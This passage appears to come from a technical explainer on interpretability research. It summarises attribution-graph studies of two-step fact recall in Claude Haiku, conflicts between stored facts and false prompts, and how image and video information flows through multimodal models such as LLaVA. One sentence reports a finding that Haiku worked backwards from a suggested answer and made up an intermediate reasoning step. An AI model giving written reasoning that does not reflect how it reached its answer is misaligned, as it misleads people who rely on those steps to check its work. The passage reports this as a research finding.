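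Single neurons usually respond to several unrelated things, which makes a diagram of neurons hard to read. The researchers therefore built a second model that imitates the first with more interpretable parts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain the method:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the outputs of all the MLPs. For Haiku, it has 30 million artificial neurons called features, of which an average of 235 are active at each token. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.
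2. For the prompt under study, they replace the MLPs with these features. They keep the attention weights and the normalisation factors at the values from the original run, and add whatever the features fail to reproduce as error terms. On this prompt, the result matches the original model exactly.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later one. With the attention weights fixed, this is the feature's activity multiplied by a constant weight.
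4. They remove the least important parts of the graph and group features with related meanings by hand.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature has an activity of 2.0 and a connection of weight 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", so it contributes 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 0.6 and a "Dallas" feature contributes 0.1, the total input to the "Austin" feature is 1.7, and most of it comes from the "Texas" feature.

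In the actual graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals. Together, these two groups promote "Austin". The graph also has direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so Haiku uses both the two-step route and a shortcut.

Yang and colleagues point out that if a model has memorised the answer to a two-step question, editing one of the underlying facts may not change that answer. For example, an edit that gave Texas a new capital could leave the link between Dallas and Austin in place.

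### How the researchers checked the graph

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active, while the "say a capital" features hardly changed. Haiku then named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, Haiku gave answers that weren't capitals.

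In the strongest test, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated California features taken from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". A direct link from Dallas to Austin can't explain this, so the answer must depend at least partly on which state the model represents. Some swaps with places other than US states also worked but needed a stronger intervention.

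Changes in other features are weaker evidence than changes in the answer, because the method holds all activity below a chosen layer at the values the graph predicts, which guarantees some agreement with the graph. The researchers also suppressed features by setting them to negative values, and typically intervened at the layer where the effect was largest.

### What the graph leaves out

The transcoder reproduces Haiku's MLP outputs with an average normalised error of 21.7%. The graph represents this missing part as error nodes, which influence other nodes but are themselves unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues also compared how the replacement model and the original respond to the same change. The responses were fairly similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but diverged much more over further layers.

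The graph also takes the attention weights as given, so it can show that information about Texas reaches the last position, but not why attention moves it there. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of the attention weights to these graphs.

The graph also doesn't reliably show which layers are involved. One feature can write to many layers, so it can replace a chain of similar features. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with separate features for each layer produced a seven-step path of "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer version reduced this path to features in layer 1. The Dallas graph therefore supports the claim that Texas comes before Austin, but it can't show whether the second lookup happens in early or late layers.

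Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying result for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present the successful ones. They say that even in those cases they found only a small part of what the model does.

Dallas may also be an easy case. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered only 8.4% of two-step questions without writing out the steps, and GPT-4o only 7.6%. But the rates were 82.6% and 84.5% when the bridge entity was a country, compared with 6.7% and 5.7% when it was a year. A US state is probably more like a country, since the same few names appear very often in training data.

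### Does writing out the steps remove the problem?

In principle, writing out the intermediate step removes the ordering problem. Once the model has written "Texas", the word enters the first layer as part of the input for the next prediction, so every layer is available for finding "Austin". Back attention also returns an intermediate result to the lower layers, but as a vector instead of a word.

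Biran and colleagues' failed prompts should be especially easy to repair this way, because the model answered both single questions correctly. After writing "John Lennon", it would only have to answer the second question. The researchers believe written reasoning would be far more effective than back-patching, but they didn't test this.

Writing out the steps doesn't help if the first one is wrong, because the second lookup then starts from the wrong entity. The written steps also may not be the ones that produced the answer. In one case, Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku worked backwards from a suggested answer and made up an intermediate result to fit it. They list as an open question how internal and written reasoning compare in mechanism and accuracy.

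### When the prompt contradicts a stored fact

A prompt can also supply an answer that conflicts with what the model learned in training. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave models a false statement followed by a question:

The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?

If a prompt says that the capital of Poland is London, a model can answer with the stored fact, Warsaw, or the stated one, London. Neither answer is clearly a mistake, because the prompt doesn't specify whether to accept the statement. One study paired 248 countries with every false capital, which gave 62,992 prompts. Models named one of the two expected cities at least 80% of the time. Because each country appears with many cities, the study can separate the effect of a common country name from that of a common city name.

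The false statement doesn't change the model's weights, so the stored fact remains available. But the state at the second "Poland" can contain information from the statement.

A model can produce "London" by copying the word from earlier in the prompt, without looking up anything about Poland. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt". Attention heads called induction heads find the earlier "Aunt" and copy the word that followed it. Attribution graphs with fixed attention weights show that "Sally" in the text leads to "Sally" in the answer, but not how the model found it. For the same reason, such a graph would probably explain little about why the model answers "London" rather than "Warsaw".

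*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu et al., 2024) studied how recalling a fact competes with repeating a false statement from the prompt. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur et al., 2025) repeated the experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B. It confirmed the main findings about where the two kinds of information are located, that attention sublayers dominate the competition, and that certain heads specialise in handling the competing information. Attention's importance is unsurprising for the answer stated in the prompt, since nothing else can carry a word such as "London" to the last position.

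Dotsinski and colleagues found that the specialised heads were much less distinct in Llama 3.1 8B (2024, 32 layers). Adjusting one or two heads in that model may therefore be less effective at controlling which answer it gives. It's unclear whether the difference comes from the model's size, its architecture or its training.

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tests the behaviour itself on many more models. It uses nearly the same capital-city questions, but also replaces the single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborates on the claim. This made the stated answer more probable in all 31 models tested. The median increase in probability was 0.19, with a range of 0.01 to 0.57, so the longer passage barely affects some models but changes the outcome in others.

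## What changes when part of the input is an image?

LLaVA, a family of open models from 2023 and 2024, puts an image in the same sequence as the words. An image encoder divides the picture into fixed-size patches and computes a vector for each. A small trained network, the projector, converts these vectors into the format of token embeddings. The model places the converted vectors before the question's embeddings and runs an ordinary decoder-only transformer over the whole sequence. In LLaVA-1.5, every image takes up 576 positions, far more than a typical question.

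Each patch has its own position, so attention knockout works as it does for words. Because the image comes before the question, the causal mask prevents the question from affecting the hidden states at the patches. The model can therefore single out the object relevant to the question only at the question's tokens or later.

### From the image to the question to the answer

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, applied knockout to four LLaVA models with 32 or 40 layers. They used six types of question from GQA, a dataset about photographs, with an average of 920 questions per type. One type asks the model to choose an attribute ("What was used to make the door, wood or metal?"), and another asks where something is ("In which part of the image is the dog?"). They kept only questions that the model answered correctly and blocked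 nine layers at a time. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers:

| Blocked route | Layers with the largest effect | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Image to question | About 0 to 4 | About −60%, averaged over all six types |
| Image to question | Around 10 | About −21%, averaged over four types, and less for the other two |
| Question to last position | Middle layers | Up to about −30% |
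| Image to last position | None | Almost none, except a slight drop for questions about location |
| Last position to itself | None | Almost none |

Visual information first moves to the question's tokens and then from them to the last position, which gets very little directly from the image. In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues place this second step in the higher layers, but their measurements show it in the middle layers.

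To find out why blocking the image hurts performance at two separate depths, the researchers divided the patches into those containing an object named in the question and all the others. Blocking the other patches caused most of the first drop, and blocking the object's patches caused most of the second. They concluded that the question's tokens first take in general information about the whole image and later take in information about the relevant objects.

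The evidence for the later step is more convincing. The image encoder has already mixed information between patches, so a background patch can contain something about the dog. There are usually more background patches too, so blocking them redistributes more attention, which could itself lower the answer's probability. A few patches with unusually long vectors may hold information about the whole image, but the pattern didn't change when Zhang and colleagues left them out.

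The other three models followed the same order, though the first drop was smaller in LLaVA-1.5-7B (32 layers). Llama3-LLaVA-NEXT-8B (32 layers) seemed to have only one drop until the researchers separated the two groups of patches.

A test without knockout supports the claim that the transfer ends early. Deleting the image's positions from the last 20 layers of LLaVA-v1.6-13B left accuracy unchanged and reduced running time by about 40%. Logit lens results are also consistent with the claim. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the correct answer's probability at the last position rose from near zero to between 20% and 70% around the middle layers. The answer first appeared in lower case, and higher layers replaced it with the capitalised form.

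### Video, sound and multiple-choice options

*From Senses to Decisions* (Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to models that take video with sound. Most of its results come from Qwen2.5-Omni 3B (36 layers, numbered from 0). The model answered multiple-choice questions, such as what a man says just before he puts on a red jacket.

Blocking the question's attention to the video and audio in the middle layers caused large drops, as did blocking the last position's attention to the question in late layers. Blocking the last position's attention to the video and audio had almost no effect. The relative importance of video and audio depended on the question. Recognising a speaker relied mainly on the video, while working out what someone said relied on both.

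From layer 31 onwards, the last position gives much more weight to the video than before, but most of this weight goes to a few attention sinks, tokens that attract attention without contributing useful content. Blocking the last position's attention to the video in these layers left accuracy at 42.24%, and blocking all text tokens from attending to both video and audio gave 42.52%. The attention weights alone would therefore have suggested a different route. Suharitdamrong and colleagues suggest that sinks may explain why Selvakumar and colleagues, in a 2026 captioning study, placed the integration of sight and sound in deep layers. They add that captioning may also use a different route.

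The question may act as the intermediary mainly because it comes after the image. In another experiment, the prompt listed four candidate images or sounds, then the question, then a reference item to match with one of the candidates. Information from the candidates and the question collected at the reference item and moved from there to the last position. A second route led from the candidates to the letters of the answer options, which also come late in the prompt.

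The options seem to matter most in a multiple-choice question. In *From Vision to Language*, Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL 7B and LLaVA-OneVision 7B videos, each with two Italian descriptions to choose from that differed in one detail, such as whether a girl walks on a carpet or on a path. They blocked different parts of the prompt from attending to the video and found that visual information enters mainly at the two descriptions. Nouns mattered for linking the text to the video, while verbs mattered more for the order of events.

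Testa and colleagues blocked all layers at once, so their study can't show at what depth this happens. Their results on the order of events are also harder to interpret. The models chose the right letter for 77% and 73% of these pairs, but gave the correct description the higher probability for only 43% and 44%. The knockout experiments used the second measure, on which the models did worse than chance even with nothing blocked.

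Zhang and colleagues found a similar role for the options in LLaVA-1.5-13B. When the model chose an attribute or a category, the second transfer brought much more image information to the correct option than to the wrong one. This pattern disappeared in questions like "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?", where the options come before the end.

### Estimating the transfer in bits

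Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, tried to measure how much the states at the image and at the question reveal about the answer in each layer. They used LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B (32 layers each) and the same six types of GQA question. They averaged the states over all image positions and over all question positions, then divided the information in these two averages into four parts:

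total = redundant + vision-unique + language-unique + synergistic

Redundant information is present in both averages. Vision-unique information is only in the image's average, and language-unique information is only in the question's. Synergistic information is available only from the two together. For example, if the image's states contain the colour of every object and the question's states contain only which object is meant, answering "red" requires both.

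In both models, vision-unique information was generally highest in the first layers and then declined, while language-unique information rose steeply from about layer 18 or 19. In the last layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, about 82% of the total was language-unique and 6% vision-unique. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model translates visual evidence into language early, rather than keeping the two separate until the end. "Language-unique" refers only to the question's positions, so this information could originally have come from the image.

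The paper's abstract puts synergy below 2%, but its table gives shares between about 2.5% and 11%. The estimates also can't be literal amounts of information, because the answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one bit. For questions such as "Are there either women or men that are running?", they add up to 13.6 bits. Wu and colleagues describe their estimates as a proxy for comparing layers.

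They checked their account by blocking the question's attention to the image in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.6-7B. They predicted that vision-unique information, synergy and the total would all rise, but this happened for only two of the six question types. For questions about location, language-unique information rose by 9.5%. They interpret this as compensation, but it fits their account poorly, because the block stops the question's states from taking anything directly from the image. If language-unique information were mostly translated visual evidence, it should have fallen sharply. The study is therefore weaker evidence for the route through the question than the changes in probability that Zhang and colleagues measured.

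### Recognising an entity too late

Suppose a model is given a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier and has to name the country it is in. The picture doesn't contain the answer, Argentina, so the model has to recognise the glacier and then retrieve a fact about it. Answering therefore takes two steps, even though the question is about only one fact.

*Too Late to Recall* proposes that many models do badly on such questions because they finish the first step too late. When the name is in the text, early MLPs can start retrieving facts at its tokens. But the vectors from LLaVA's image encoder don't resemble token embeddings, and they become more like the states of words only deeper in the language model. If the model recognises the glacier only in the middle layers, the early MLPs have already run. Biran and colleagues described the same ordering problem for two-step questions in text. A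 2024 study of LLaVA-1.5-7B by Cohen and colleagues proposed a related explanation, that too few layers remain after the model has processed the image.

The researchers measured the problem with 15,000 questions about images from Wikipedia. They asked each model to identify the pictured entity and discarded the question if the model failed. For the remaining questions, they compared the model's answer with that of the original language model, which received the entity's name in the text. Of 14 models, 11 did worse with images. The table shows the share of 1,000 questions that six of them answered correctly. The last two columns show the results when the prompt asked for written reasoning before the answer.

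| Model | Name in text | Image | Name in text, with reasoning | Image, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 23% | 46% | 28% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |

Every model had already identified the entity, so failing to recognise it can't explain the gap. But a model can name an entity that it recognises only in its late layers, while retrieving a fact about the entity requires further processing.

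Some of LLaVA's gap may come from its further training on images, which also changed the weights of its language model and may have made it forget some facts or become worse at answering questions. Giving LLaVA itself the name in text would show how much of the gap comes from the image. The smallest gaps, such as the two points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, could also be due to chance.

### Evidence for late recognition

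The researchers next looked for the sublayers involved, comparing three LLaVA models with Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They added noise to the entity's name or to the image positions, then used gradients to estimate how much restoring each sublayer's clean output would help reverse the effect of the noise. When the name was in text, the language models relied on the two sites known from causal tracing, an early one at the name and a later one at the last position. When the entity was shown in an image, Gemma and Qwen still used both sites, but the LLaVA models used only the later one.

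They also trained a linear classifier on each layer's states at the question's tokens to recognise which of 50 kinds of object an image showed. The classifiers did poorly until the middle-to-late layers in the LLaVA models, but did well from the first layers in Gemma and Qwen. Gemma was trained on images and text together from the beginning, and Qwen had unusually extensive training on images. The researchers think this is how the two models avoid the problem.

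The poor early results may be consistent with the finding that image information reaches the question in layers 0 to 4 of LLaVA-1.5-13B. That information may be too general to identify an object, or in a form that a linear classifier can't read. The classifier also had to recognise common categories of object, which may be easier than recognising a particular glacier.

For each LLaVA model, the most direct test used 100 questions that the original language model answered correctly and LLaVA got wrong. The researchers took the language model's early MLP outputs at the entity's name and inserted them into LLaVA. This corrected 35% of the wrong answers on average, compared with 16% when they inserted the outputs at a random position.

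So LLaVA can use the results of early fact lookup when it gets them, but the difference between 35% and 16% somewhat overstates the evidence. The researchers chose the insertion point by estimating where it would most favour the language model's answer, which was always correct in this test. The random positions didn't have this advantage. The inserted outputs also come from a model that has read the name, so the repair shows what LLaVA lacks but not why.

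### Results that late recognition doesn't explain

Back-patching repaired only 13% of the failures, fewer than inserting MLP outputs at random positions did. If timing were the only problem, it should have repaired more, because it gives the early MLPs states from layers where the model has already recognised the entity. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the researchers moved states from layers 27–37 to layers 13–23, which may still be too late for the early MLPs. In the other two models, they moved states to layers 1–11, so late insertion can't explain the result. The states at the image may never take a form that the early MLPs can use, even after the model has recognised the entity.

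The results with written reasoning are also mixed. If the hypothesis is right, writing out the name should largely solve the problem, as with two-step questions in text. Reasoning removed the gap for Pixtral-12B and more than half of it for LLaVA-1.5-13B. But LLaVA-1.5-7B got slightly worse, which the researchers attribute partly to less structured answers, and LLaVA-MORE-8B improved by no more than its language model did. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 15 points even though it already recognised entities early. Written reasoning must therefore help for other reasons too, so its success can't confirm the hypothesis.

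*Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Basu, Grayson and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict the claim that LLaVA lacks an early site. MLPs in layers 1 to 4 mattered most in LLaVA-7B, compared with layers 4 to 7 in Vicuna-7B, a text-only model. Basu and colleagues concluded that LLaVA retrieves facts even earlier than a text-only model does.

The two studies corrupted different parts of the input. *Too Late to Recall* added noise to the image. Basu and colleagues found that adding noise to the image's many positions made the answer hard to restore, so they left the image intact and changed the question. For a picture of the Space Needle, they replaced "this building" in "Which city is this building located in?" with "Taj Mahal". They then restored clean outputs one group of layers at a time and measured how far "Seattle" recovered.

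Restoring early outputs at those words may mostly bring back the meaning of "this building", which later layers can then use to identify the landmark from the image. So the results don't show that the early MLPs contain the link between the Space Needle and Seattle. The comparison with Vicuna is also loose, because the researchers restored single layers in LLaVA but needed windows of five layers in Vicuna.

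Basu and colleagues also measured what attention copies during a normal run. The words "this building" received most of their visual information in the first layer, from the last 36 or so of the 576 patches. The researchers suggest that these patches summarise the image. But in the first layer, no patch has yet received information from the others within the language model, so any summary would have to come from the image encoder. Alternatively, the last patches may have more influence because they are closest to the question. Information moved from "this building" to the last position mainly in layers 16 and 17.

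To support their claim about storage, the researchers corrected about 450 wrong answers by editing a single early MLP. The average probability of the correct answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82, and to 0.76 for reworded questions. Editing early layers worked better than editing later ones. But as with text models, successful edits don't establish where LLaVA stores its facts.

### Text and images stage by stage

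| Stage | Text only | Image and text |
|---|---|---|
| The entity enters the model | A few tokens of a name | Hundreds of patch positions |
| The model identifies the entity | By layer 6 of 40 for "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B | Middle-to-late layers in LLaVA; from the first layers in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| Early sublayers at the entity's positions help to recall facts | Yes, at the name | Not in the LLaVA models that *Too Late to Recall* tested; yes in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
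| Other words take in information about the entity | Possible, but knockout studies of GPT-2 XL didn't isolate it | Layers 0–4 and around layer 10 of 40 in LLaVA-1.5-13B |
| The last position reads directly from the entity | Middle-upper layers of GPT-2 XL (48 layers); blocking it costs up to 60% | Almost no effect in LLaVA and Qwen2.5-Omni |
| The last position reads from the other words | Earlier layers of GPT-2 XL; blocking it costs 35–45% | Middle layers of LLaVA-1.5-13B; blocking it costs up to 30% |
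| The answer becomes readable at the last position | Mostly upper layers in GPT-2 XL | Around the middle in LLaVA-1.5-13B |

The two columns differ in task as well as model. Most of the image studies test perception of things visible in the picture, while the text studies test recall of facts stored in the weights. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left questions that need outside knowledge out of their main experiments. A model may finish earlier on a question such as whether a door is wooden simply because answering it doesn't require recalling a stored fact.

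They partly addressed this with two more datasets, OKVQA and A-OKVQA, whose questions do require outside knowledge. LLaVA-1.5-13B showed the same order of stages. But these datasets don't isolate a subject, a relation and an attribute as CounterFact does, and many of their questions may depend on general knowledge rather than facts about a named entity. *Too Late to Recall* comes closer to a matched comparison because it tests recall of the same facts with names and with pictures, though it doesn't use knockout to trace how information moves between positions.

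Zhang and colleagues gave Vicuna-1.5-13B, the language model on which LLaVA-1.5-13B is based, detailed written captions in place of the photographs. As with images, the last position took information from the question in the middle layers, but it also took information directly from the captions in lower layers. Both models answered the same two types of question, so the task can't explain why this direct route is nearly absent with images. The difference must come from the form of the input or from LLaVA's additional training.
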